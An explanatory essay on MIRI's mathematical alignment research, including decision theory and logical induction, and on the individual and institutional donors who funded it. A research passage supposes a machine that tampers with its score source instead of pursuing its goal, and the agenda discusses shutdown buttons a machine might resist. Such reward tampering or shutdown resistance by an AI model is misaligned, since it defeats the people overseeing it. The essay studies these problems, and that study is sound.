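# The individual and community donors behind MIRI's mathematical alignment research

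## What is MIRI, and what research did its donors pay for?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger that machines more capable than people could pose to humanity. Its best-known research, which it calls agent foundations, consists of theorems about how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, handle uncertainty about logic, and trust the machines it builds. For much of its history, MIRI relied on gifts from individuals, including wealthy technology investors, cryptocurrency holders, and readers of LessWrong, a web forum about rational thinking. The work these gifts funded depended largely on when they were made.

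### From conferences to theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the organisation in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its purpose, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In its early years the institute produced some theory, such as Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), and a programming language for AI that it abandoned in 2003. From 2006 to 2012 its most visible activity was a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. In the same period Yudkowsky started LessWrong and wrote the long series of essays on rationality that drew the site's first readers.

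MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal describes technical research as the organisation's main focus from 2000 to about 2022 (MIRI 2025). But Luke Muehlhauser, its director from 2011 to 2015, said in a conversation published by MIRI (2014) that for most of its history the organisation had been busy with strategy research, community-building and rationality training, which other groups had since taken over. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that mainly distributes the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, similarly dates the start of MIRI's full-time technical research to 2013. Muehlhauser was describing his own organisation's recent past, and his account better fits the record of conferences and essays. Donors in 2008 therefore paid mostly for advocacy, along with some theory.

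The organization took the name MIRI in January 2013, when it turned to mathematics. It released a formal research agenda in December 2014, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each major problem area. The team had three researchers in mid-2015 and seven in early 2017. In 2016 MIRI assigned about half of its research time to a second agenda, closer to the machine learning systems of the day, but that work shrank in 2017 when the people doing it left for other projects. From 2017 MIRI left a growing share of its research unpublished. It later wound down the mathematical programme and now works mainly on public communication and policy. Its best-known recent product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

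### Why mathematics had to come first

Soares, who had just become executive director, described MIRI's method in an essay (MIRI 2015). Researchers would look for problems by asking what they still couldn't solve if the task were far easier. As an example, Soares asked what program you would write if you had a computer the size of Jupiter and a very simple goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible.

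Nobody knew how to program a machine to make diamond, even with unlimited computing power. With that much power, a programmer could build a machine that earns the highest possible score from some outside source. The machine would treat every possible program as a hypothesis about its surroundings, discard those that contradict its observations, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the actions they predict will score best. But it could only read a predicted score from each hypothesis and could not look inside it for carbon atoms. If it could tamper with the source of the scores, its highest-scoring plan would probably be to do that instead of making diamond. A goal that refers to atoms may also lose its meaning once the machine adopts a better physics in which atoms are no longer basic. Because unlimited computing power would not fix these problems, Soares concluded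 that a concept was missing, which faster hardware would not supply.

MIRI hoped to do for reasoning in general what Claude Shannon had done for chess, and to do it before somebody built a very powerful machine by trial and error. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play it perfectly, given unlimited time. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came forty-six years after Shannon's paper. It did not run his perfect method, but it relied on the same ideas, game trees and backtracking search. Shannon had an advantage that MIRI's comparison leaves out. Everyone already agreed on what winning at chess meant, so anyone could see whether a theory of chess addressed the right problem.

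The case also assumed that builders must design safety in from the start. In the conversation with Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky said that you probably could not put a safe architecture on top of a large AI system that someone had already assembled from miscellaneous parts. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in the process they can add it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained perceptual components whose workings nobody understood. This disagreement matters because if engineers can make a system safe late in its development, whatever its design, a theory of ideal reasoning worked out decades ahead is much less urgent.

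### The main problems

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lays out MIRI's research agenda. Three of the problems it describes recur throughout MIRI's published work.

Decision theory studies what it means for an action to be the best one available. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If a program plays this game against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends betrayal. But the copy is bound to make the same move, so both betray and get the worse outcome. A theory that avoids this has to define what would have happened if a fixed program had done something it does not do. It also has to define what counts as a copy, including whether the same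 procedure in another programming language qualifies, and whether a program that makes the same choice 98% of the time does.

Uncertainty about logic arises when a reasoner has all the facts but has not yet worked out what follows from them. Soares and Fallenstein picture a box containing a very complicated machine, which takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the machine knows which chute the ball will come out of, but a real reasoner can have the full blueprint and still have to guess.

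The problem of how a machine can trust a smarter successor that it designs is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The machine cannot check in advance everything its successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It needs general grounds for trust, and the obvious ones would be that the successor reasons the same way and that this reasoning is sound. But Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A machine that requires proof therefore cannot certify a successor that uses the same rules of proof.

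The agenda also covers how a machine should model a world that includes the machine, how it can learn what people value ("value specification"), and how to design it so that people can correct its mistakes ("error tolerance"). A standard exercise in error tolerance is to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

### A worked example: logical induction

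MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) calls logical induction "possibly our most significant technical result to date", so it is a fair example of the best research that donors funded.

The puzzle behind it is old. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The axioms of arithmetic imply every statement that can be proved from them, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of any such statement, however long its proof, as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a long enough calculation proves it, so the perfect reasoner is already certain of it. But this rule doesn't help someone who hasn't computed the digit decide how likely it is to be a 7.

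*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the perfect reasoner with a market. Each mathematical statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the probability the reasoner gives to φ that day, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. A slow process produces proofs one after another. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the market's prices, and they must be efficient, meaning that their running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

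Let V be the value of a trader's holdings under any assignment of true and false to the open statements that does not contradict what the slow process has proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, across all days and all such assignments, V never falls below some fixed loss −b but has no upper bound. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" keep trading at 20 cents for very large n, long before anyone can compute the digit. A trader sells a hundred such shares for $20. About ten of the digits turn out to be sevens, so it pays out about $10 and keeps the other $10. If it limits its open bets until earlier ones settle, it can repeat this forever while its possible loss stays bounded. Prices that meet the criterion cannot allow this, so they must settle near 10 cents, which matches the probability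 a sensible person would give if they couldn't compute the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices. Roughly, for any one trader there are prices at which it places no orders. The algorithm lists all the efficient traders and merges their orders into those of a single combined trader, adding more traders each day. It sets each day's prices so that the combined trader has nothing to gain.

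They collect from the literature seventeen properties that good reasoning about logic ought to have. They designed the algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and they prove that it has ten more, such as prices that become logically consistent in the limit. The remaining five include one that no computable method can combine with the others, and two that concern efficient use of computing time, both of which the algorithm fails outright.

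One of the ten bears directly on the problem of trusting a successor. If it is given that a logical inductor will later assign a statement a high probability, the inductor assigns it a high probability now, even if the statement's present price is low. This self-trust survives self-reference. If a sentence states that its own price on day n is below 50 cents, its price moves extremely close to 50 cents and fluctuates above and below in a pattern no efficient program can predict. MIRI had planned to set Vingean reflection aside in 2016 for lack of tools, but this result revived it.

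Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and cannot prioritize some questions over others. Its guarantees hold only in the limit or after delays for which the paper gives poor bounds.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gives an example of how this research could bear on the safety of a real system. An AI that learns what people want by watching them sees someone make a losing chess move. If it models the person as a perfect reasoner, it will infer that they wanted to lose. If its model allows for people who have not worked out what their moves entail, it can infer that they made a mistake. Logical induction describes this kind of limited reasoner in idealised form.

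Soares (2016) makes the broader argument in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He argued that engineers will need a principled understanding of how an advanced AI does its abstract reasoning, and that a theory of logical uncertainty would serve them as probability theory already does. This requires that the reasoning of real machines resemble the ideal closely enough for the theory to describe it, and that the people who build them know the theory and use it. Soares thought that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be logic-based. He traced most of his disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers to two beliefs, neither of which the paper's theorems address: that safety is very hard to achieve without principled understanding, and that basic research can change which kind of powerful AI arrives first.

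### Is the proof right, and does it help?

A donor with the right training, or with a friend who had it, could check whether MIRI's proofs were correct. At least one documented check led to a correction. In 2016 an outside reviewer of another MIRI paper, on prediction when feedback arrives late, objected that the proof of a central lemma did not establish what it claimed. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published the missing steps, so a third party could inspect both the flaw and the repair.

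There was no comparable way to check the research's relevance. The machines that the theory was meant to make safer did not exist, so nobody could test it on one. Soares wrote that choosing which problems to pursue was "very much a question of mathematical intuition", that such intuitions were really difficult to pass on, and that a record of solving problems, or failing to, should make them easier to judge. But that record would only show whether MIRI could solve the problems it chose, not whether they were the right ones.

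When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016, it assessed the relevance of the research separately from its progress. It asked its technical advisers about both, and commissioned eight academics to help assess only progress. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours on the agenda, mainly on its relevance. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning (training large neural networks on data), the approach the field has since taken. However, Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's value particularly tentative. On progress, the reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive.

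MIRI had forecast that last verdict, saying that reviewers would probably react this way whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, their lukewarm reaction was weak evidence against MIRI. Yudkowsky went further in comments he wrote before the review. He thought that techniques that would one day work in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, of the kind that make a reviewer say "Oh I could have thought of that", and that hard-looking proofs marked the places where MIRI was "flailing around". A donor who accepted this could not judge MIRI's success by how impressive its theorems were.

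Logical induction did win admirers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has no post at MIRI, called it a "major 130-page paper" in his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017*, Open Philanthropy cites a very positive review by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation as a main reason for renewing and increasing its support. The review persuaded Open Philanthropy that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, and there was still no experiment that could settle whether the research was useful.

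### The marks MIRI gave itself

MIRI produced results, but few whose value to AI safety an outsider can test. Besides logical induction, two papers co-authored by MIRI researchers or associates appeared in 2016 at UAI, a leading AI conference. Earlier work had proved that programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without becoming exploitable.

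MIRI also graded its progress every year and compared the grades with forecasts. MIRI (2016) gave the grades in words, and MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) converted them to numbers, where 1 means "limited" progress, 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable".

| Area | 2015 (forecast) | 2016 (forecast) | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 |
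| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 |

The marks rate the largest technical result in each area, so a 5 means the mathematics was deep and does not measure how much the work improved safety. MIRI did the work, set the forecasts and awarded the marks, but it also published its misses, including error tolerance two years in a row. The high marks went to the most abstract areas, and the low marks went to error tolerance and value specification. Those two areas deal with whether people could correct a machine and what it would aim at, so they are the closest to how a real system would behave.

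For 2017, MIRI grouped the work under new headings. Decision theory scored 3 and "embedded world-models" scored 2, both as forecast, while "robust delegation" scored 4 against a forecast of 1. Error tolerance and value specification no longer had their own rows. Embedded world-models replaced logical uncertainty and naturalized induction. The later review lists the 2016 forecast for this heading as 3, but the earlier document lists it as 5. This may be a slip, but it makes MIRI appear to have beaten a forecast it had only met. The 2017 scores covered only public research, so they left out the unpublished work on which MIRI was by then spending more and more of its donors' money.

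## How much of the money came from individuals?

Almost all of MIRI's money came originally from private fortunes. Individuals who chose to give to MIRI themselves provided about two-thirds of it, and institutional grantmakers allocated most of the rest. But from 2013 to 2021, the main years of the mathematical programme, those grantmakers covered slightly more than half of MIRI's spending. Individuals' share was smaller in those years because the largest individual gift arrived in 2021, late in the programme, and MIRI still had some of it in reserve four years later.

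### The largest sources

MIRI has had 4,872 contributors. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026, lists the total given by each donor of $5,000 or more who wishes to be named. Its entries, about 180 of them, add up to $39.8 million. It omits anonymous donors, but three of them appear without amounts in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, which lists donors of at least $500,000. The table below combines the two lists.

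| Source | Listed total | Whose fortune | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Ethereum investor (2018 and 2021) | None; probably over $15.9 million | Donor's own | Donor |
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Staff; from 2019 a committee |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | $5,411,216 | Donor's own | Donor |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $3,372,000 | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | Tallinn, on the advice of recommenders |
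| A second anonymous Ethereum investor (2026) | None; probably $1.6–5.4 million | Donor's own | Donor |
| Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype | $1,631,447 | Donor's own | Donor |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal | Thiel |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $1,101,000 | Largely Tallinn | BERI |
| A third anonymous Ethereum investor (2017) | None; gave $1.01 million in 2017 | Donor's own | Donor |
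| Long-Term Future Fund | $788,994 | Many donors, pooled | Fund managers |
| Jed McCaleb, developer of the Ripple and Stellar currencies | $773,137 | Donor's own | Donor |
| Loren Merritt, software developer | $750,000 | Donor's own | Donor |
| Edwin Evans, technology entrepreneur and MIRI board member | $639,196 | Donor's own | Donor |
| Richard Schwall, founder of a small charity on existential risk | $573,730 | Donor's own | Donor |
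| Blake Borgeson, biotechnology entrepreneur and MIRI board member | $510,492 | Donor's own | Donor |

The estimate in the top row rests on two pieces of evidence. First, MIRI places this investor ahead of Open Philanthropy in a list otherwise ordered almost entirely by size. Second, according to tax filings collected by ProPublica, MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021. Half of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of 2020 would account for $3.9 million of that, and Buterin for at most $4.6 million. Apart from this investor, nobody else on the list could have supplied more than a small part of the remaining $17 million or so.

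The listed totals may also count some money twice, because they include "matching funds leveraged". If one person gives $10,000 and another donor matches it, MIRI may credit the first person with $20,000 and count the matching $10,000 again under the donor who paid it. The distortion looks small where the separate gifts are on record. MIRI reported that Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin in 2017, and his listed total is one dollar less. BERI's total is within $1,000 of the sum of the three grants that MIRI announced in 2017, 2019 and 2020.

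Open Philanthropy's listed total exceeds its grants for MIRI's own use by about $1.2 million. Part of the gap is money that passed through MIRI to AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop. Open Philanthropy gave that project $100,000 this way, and Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* records another $50,000. The rest could be further grants of this kind or credit for matching.

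### Three ways of counting

The table below shows the share of the money that came from individuals under three definitions of a donor. The right-hand column adds the three anonymous investors at the lowest amounts that fit the evidence, which total $18.6 million.

| Who counts as the donor | Named donors only | With anonymous donors |
|---|---|---|
| The name on the cheque | 40% | 59% |
| The owner of the fortune | 99% | 99% |
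| Whoever took the decision | 46–54% | 63–69% |

Classifying donations by the name on the cheque makes the Thiel Foundation an institutional donor, although one man funded it. Tallinn's money counts as individual when he gave it to MIRI directly and as institutional when it went through SFF.

Tracing the money back to individual fortunes removes that problem, but it leaves only $565,000 on the institutional side. That money came from a few companies and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from technology, and some of it also originated with private donors. This count does show that a few fortunes supplied most of the named total. Moskovitz and Tuna supplied 40%, Tallinn about 15% (counting everything from SFF and BERI), Buterin 14% and Thiel 4%. The 150 or so people and couples who gave between $5,000 and $100,000 supplied just under a tenth.

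Who made the decision matters most in explaining why donors accepted research they could hardly check. Moskovitz and Tuna owned the money behind Open Philanthropy's grants, but its staff reviewed the research and decided which grants to make. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began setting the size of each grant by averaging the votes of a committee of staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations concerned. MIRI (2019) explained this procedure when it announced the first grant made this way. These grants are institutional, unlike Buterin's gifts, although the money for both came from technology fortunes.

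SFF is the hardest to classify because it distributes mainly Tallinn's money, but several recommenders advise on where it should go. Treating its grants as Tallinn's decisions raises the individual share of the named total from 46% to 54%. BERI, a charity that supports research on threats to human survival, also drew largely on Tallinn's money, but it chose its own grants, so its $1.1 million counts here as institutional. The Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from effective altruists, and its managers pick the recipients, so people who gave to it may have had no opinion about MIRI.

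Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, contributed nothing to MIRI's $7,703,750 grant from Open Philanthropy, although MIRI (2020) credited him with $1.46 million of it when announcing the grant. Delo had agreed to let Open Philanthropy distribute some $5 million a year, but Open Philanthropy dropped the arrangement after he faced legal charges. In an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) wrote that Open Philanthropy had never received any money from Delo and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for everything.

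Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* still lists the grant as $6,243,750, the full sum less Delo's expected share. Anyone who adds up MIRI's funding from Good Ventures' database will therefore get a total that is $1.46 million too low.

### Income and spending by year

The totals above cover 26 years and several kinds of work, so they cannot show who funded which work. The yearly figures for 2010 to 2024 come from tax filings, as given in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The 2025 figures come from MIRI's *Financial Statements* for that year, whose total income includes unrealized investment gains that the tax filings leave out. All sums are in millions of dollars.

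| Year | Contributions | Total income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2011 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 2012 | 1.01 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 2013 | 1.33 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2014 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.52 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
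| 2019 | 4.55 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |
| 2025 | 2.29 | 4.58 | 7.66 | 12.37 |

"Contributions" here covers both individual gifts and institutional grants, because the summary figures from the tax filings do not separate them.

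### Who carried MIRI before 2016?

In its first decade the Singularity Institute depended on a few wealthy people. A LessWrong reader who was thinking of donating went through its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and posted the results as *SIAI* (2011). In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Together these gifts came to $323,000, most of that year's public support. The reader had expected many small gifts from futurists and rationalists, and said this prediction had been badly wrong.

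Thiel's share was still large a few years later. In early 2011, the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, according to the notes in Karnofsky (2011). That would put his share between 36% and 50%. The staff's figures were rough estimates, and the tax filing for 2010 lists higher contributions, $756,000, which would lower his share to about a third.

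The institute had little to fall back on if such a donor left. It reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, and at the end of 2010 its net assets would have covered about eight months of spending. Besides gifts, it had fees and other programme income, chiefly from the Singularity Summit. These made up 17% of its total income in 2010 and 30% in 2011, but fell to about $1,200 in 2013, when MIRI turned to mathematics.

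From then until Open Philanthropy's first grant, individuals paid for nearly everything. MIRI received $4.2 million in contributions from 2013 to 2015 and spent $3.3 million. Among the larger institutions on its list, only the Future of Life Institute could have given a substantial sum in those years, and even its whole $412,252 would be about a tenth of the contributions. Single gifts could still change a year's total considerably. By MIRI's count, a third of its 2013 contributions came from one donation of Ripple by McCaleb.

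MIRI used individuals' money to hire its first team of mathematicians and publish its agenda in 2014. No professional grantmaker had yet reviewed the programme and chosen to fund it. Work on the agenda was well under way by the time Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme.

### How far did institutional grants cover the budget?

Open Philanthropy made four grants for MIRI's general support and one for a specific project.

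| Awarded | Amount | Purpose and term |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | General support, one year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support, three years |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Retraining people for work on AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support, two years |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support, two years |

They add up to $14.8 million. The 2019 grant was $2,112,500 at first, and Open Philanthropy increased it that November.

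MIRI still relied mainly on other donors after the first grant. The grant was equal to 22% of MIRI's contributions in 2016, and MIRI (2016) called it "our second-largest single contribution". It came shortly after Borgeson gave $300,000, and MIRI said it still assumed continued support from other donors in its plans to grow.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy set out to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. Its yearly payment of $1.25 million came to 59% of what MIRI spent in 2017. But MIRI's spending nearly tripled in two years, and the grants did not keep up. Open Philanthropy's payments for 2018, which MIRI put at $1.4 million, covered 38% of spending. The roughly $2.3 million it planned to pay in 2019, before the increase in November, also came to 38%.

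The 2020 grant raised the share to its highest point. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year for two years, which MIRI expected to cover about 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. MIRI spent $14.5 million over the two years, and the grants covered 60% of that. In 2020, BERI added $300,000, half of what MIRI had been counting on, and the Long-Term Future Fund added $100,000, bringing institutional grants to about 62% of that year's spending.

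This was a large change in four years, but Open Philanthropy had not become convinced that the research was valuable. When it announced the 2020 grant, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that the committee's combined judgment had set the amount. Individual donors would have been reading too much into the growing grants if they took them as a sign that experts had checked and approved the mathematics.

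Individuals' share of the money from 2013 to 2021 depends on whether one counts what MIRI received or what it spent. MIRI received $55.7 million in contributions. Open Philanthropy's five grants and BERI's three total $15.9 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds had given over $670,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Together, these grants equal 30% of the contributions. But MIRI spent only $31.4 million over the same period. If it used each grant in the period it was given for, institutions covered 53% of the spending, and individuals and investment income covered the rest.

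### When did MIRI spend the gifts?

MIRI saved much of what individuals gave, so a gift could later pay for work other than what had attracted the donor. By its own count, MIRI raised $5,849,500 in 2017 and spent just under $2.1 million. Cryptocurrency made up about 42% of the contributions. The largest cryptocurrency gifts, besides Calderon's, were $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and $764,970 from Buterin, both in ether, the currency of Ethereum. Even without cryptocurrency, MIRI would have raised about $3.4 million, 1.5 times the previous year's total.

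MIRI used this surplus to grow. It had begun research that relied much more on programming and experiments, and it was recruiting engineers. A donor who gave in December 2017 because of the logical induction theorem may therefore have helped pay an engineer's salary in 2019, for work whose results MIRI kept private. The accounts cannot show how often this happened, because MIRI did not keep each unrestricted gift in a separate fund.

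The gap was far wider in 2021, when contributions were almost four times spending. MIRI finished that year with net assets of $29.6 million, more than it had spent in the previous eleven years combined. It has spent more than its income every year since. From 2022 to 2025 it spent $26.4 million and received $5.7 million in contributions, drawing most of the difference from reserves.

By then the purpose of the spending was changing too. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025) and the audit for the following year divide the cost of its programmes into research and outreach:

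| Year | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5.10 million | $0.95 million |
| 2024 | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |

The audits group mathematics with other work under "research" and give no separate figure for it. Some of the money for these years came from gifts that donors had barred MIRI from using before certain dates. MIRI held $8.6 million in such gifts at the end of 2023. The last $6.1 million became available in 2025, when MIRI spent more than twice as much on outreach as on research. It spent $350,309 on advertising that year, up from $250 in 2024.

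Unlike the tax summaries, the audits also separate grants from other contributions. Grants made up three-quarters of the small sums that MIRI raised in 2023 and 2024, but its main support in those years still came from individuals rather than institutions, because it was spending mostly what individuals had given in 2021. Other contributions fell to $173,568 in 2024, then recovered to almost $1.5 million in 2025, when grants came to about $0.8 million.

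Some of the largest totals on MIRI's donor list include money given after the mathematical programme ended, which cannot have sustained it. SFF had given nearly $900,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum, so about $2.5 million of its $3.4 million came later. The anonymous investor gave in 2026. However, at the end of 2025 MIRI held $192,911 that donors had reserved for an "Eisenstat Research Program", presumably the work of Sam Eisenstat, a researcher it hired in 2017. This was less than 2% of its net assets.

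## Why did Peter Thiel and the first backers pay, and why did Thiel stop?

The Singularity Institute's first large backers were two of its founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supported it until November 2002. They stopped because their money ran out, as they said at the time. Peter Thiel began giving in 2005 and stopped about ten years later. His best-known explanation for stopping dates from 2023, and parts of it do not fit the record.

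### What the Atkinses paid for

The institute that the Atkinses funded meant to build a superhuman AI. It became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001. According to its description in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it was studying "seed AI", meaning AI designed to understand and rewrite itself, and "Friendly AI", meaning goals that would keep such an AI benevolent. It was also starting to urge other AI projects to adopt Friendly AI. Three months later it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, but it abandoned the language in 2003.

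Some people in the founders' circle expected a "Singularity", a time when machines would overtake human intelligence and change the world very quickly. They thought that bringing it about sooner was itself a reason to give. In a mailing-list discussion that Atkins joined in October 2000, one participant supposed that a futurist group could bring the Singularity forward by four days. The participant reckoned that this would be equivalent to saving six lives for ten dollars, which the Red Cross could hardly match. Another participant objected that the Singularity might destroy billions of lives instead. The institute hoped to get the benefits of a self-improving machine without the disaster by pursuing seed AI and Friendly AI together.

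The Atkinses' support ended for reasons unrelated to this argument. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, quoted a message from Brian Atkins, who blamed "a long series of personal financial issues". The couple stayed on the board, and Atkins stressed that they still thought the institute was well worth helping. He did not expect the loss to affect the institute's plans or the donations in its main fund. The title of Yudkowsky's reply suggests that the loss mainly affected his own research fellowship. The couple are not on MIRI's list of top contributors, which names only donors who want recognition, so the list does not show how much they gave.

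### How Thiel became the largest donor

In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Thiel lived and worked. He had made tens of millions of dollars from PayPal's sale to eBay in 2002, and he ran a hedge fund, Clarium Capital. Timelines Wiki counts his support among the achievements of Tyler Emerson, who directed the institute from 2004 to 2009. *The Optimist*, a book about Sam Altman of OpenAI, dates the start of Thiel's funding to 2005, in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. That December the institute opened a fundraiser in which Thiel matched other people's gifts, and in February 2006 he joined its board of advisers.

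Thiel also supported the institute publicly. He and Emerson moderated the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University in May 2006, and Clarium co-sponsored it. Thiel was master of ceremonies at the next summit, in 2007.

By early 2011 the institute depended heavily on Thiel, because the $250,000 he had given over the previous year made up between a third and a half of its income. According to Karnofsky's notes of his conversation with the staff that February, the institute had four full-time employees, whose salaries came to about $226,000, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky. The staff put total costs at around $500,000 a year, so Thiel's money would have covered about half. The institute's tax filing for 2010 shows $640,000 of spending, which would make his share closer to two-fifths.

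Only a small part of this money can have gone to mathematics. The staff named decision theory and "friendliness theory" among their main kinds of work, and said a central question in this work was how to build something that keeps changing its own source code while keeping one overall goal. Some of the visiting fellows were trying to formalise a decision theory. But Yudkowsky was turning his essays on rationality into books, and other staff were trying to get papers published to improve the institute's standing with academics. Michael Vassar, its president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as diet and nutrition.

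The institute's staff could also cite Thiel as a reference. When Karnofsky complained that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute's mission and its ability to carry it out, the staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as their two biggest endorsers. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel and was still unconvinced, so he asked to talk to Tallinn instead.

### Was the institute one of several long bets?

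While he was giving, Thiel argued publicly for backing strange ideas in general. Late in 2010 he invited a couple of hundred wealthy people to an event in San Francisco called "Breakthrough Philanthropy" and offered to match their gifts to eight organisations. These included the Singularity Institute; the SENS Foundation, which aims to reverse ageing; the Seasteading Institute, which wants to found independent cities at sea; and the X Prize Foundation, which runs competitions for new technology.

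Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reported that Thiel distinguished "extensive" technology, which copies what already works, from "intensive" technology, which makes the best things in the world dramatically better. He admitted that the eight groups might sound "really weird and really strange" to outsiders, but argued that anything nobody had done before would probably look weird.

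If Thiel is right, a donor should not reject a project merely because it sounds odd. But a hopeless idea can be as new as a good one, so donors can't use his argument to tell the two apart. The argument applied equally to all eight groups, whether they worked on AI or floating cities, so it gave no particular reason to think the institute's research was sound. Someone who gave for Thiel's reason would not have needed to check that research first.

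The size of his other gifts also suggests that the institute was one bet among several. In September 2006 Thiel pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation for research on postponing ageing, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) reported. That pledge is more than twice the $1,627,000 total that MIRI lists for the Thiel Foundation. In April 2008 he pledged $500,000 to the newly founded Seasteading Institute, and by 2011 press reports put his total support for it at $1.25 million. That is about three-quarters of what MIRI received, given over about three years rather than about ten.

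A biography of Thiel on Cato Unbound, a libertarian web magazine, lists the same three causes. It describes the Singularity Institute as a body that "promotes the development of artificial intelligence", without mentioning safety. Thiel may not have written the biography, and a one-line description has to leave things out, but it shows that people could take the institute for a group that wanted more AI sooner.

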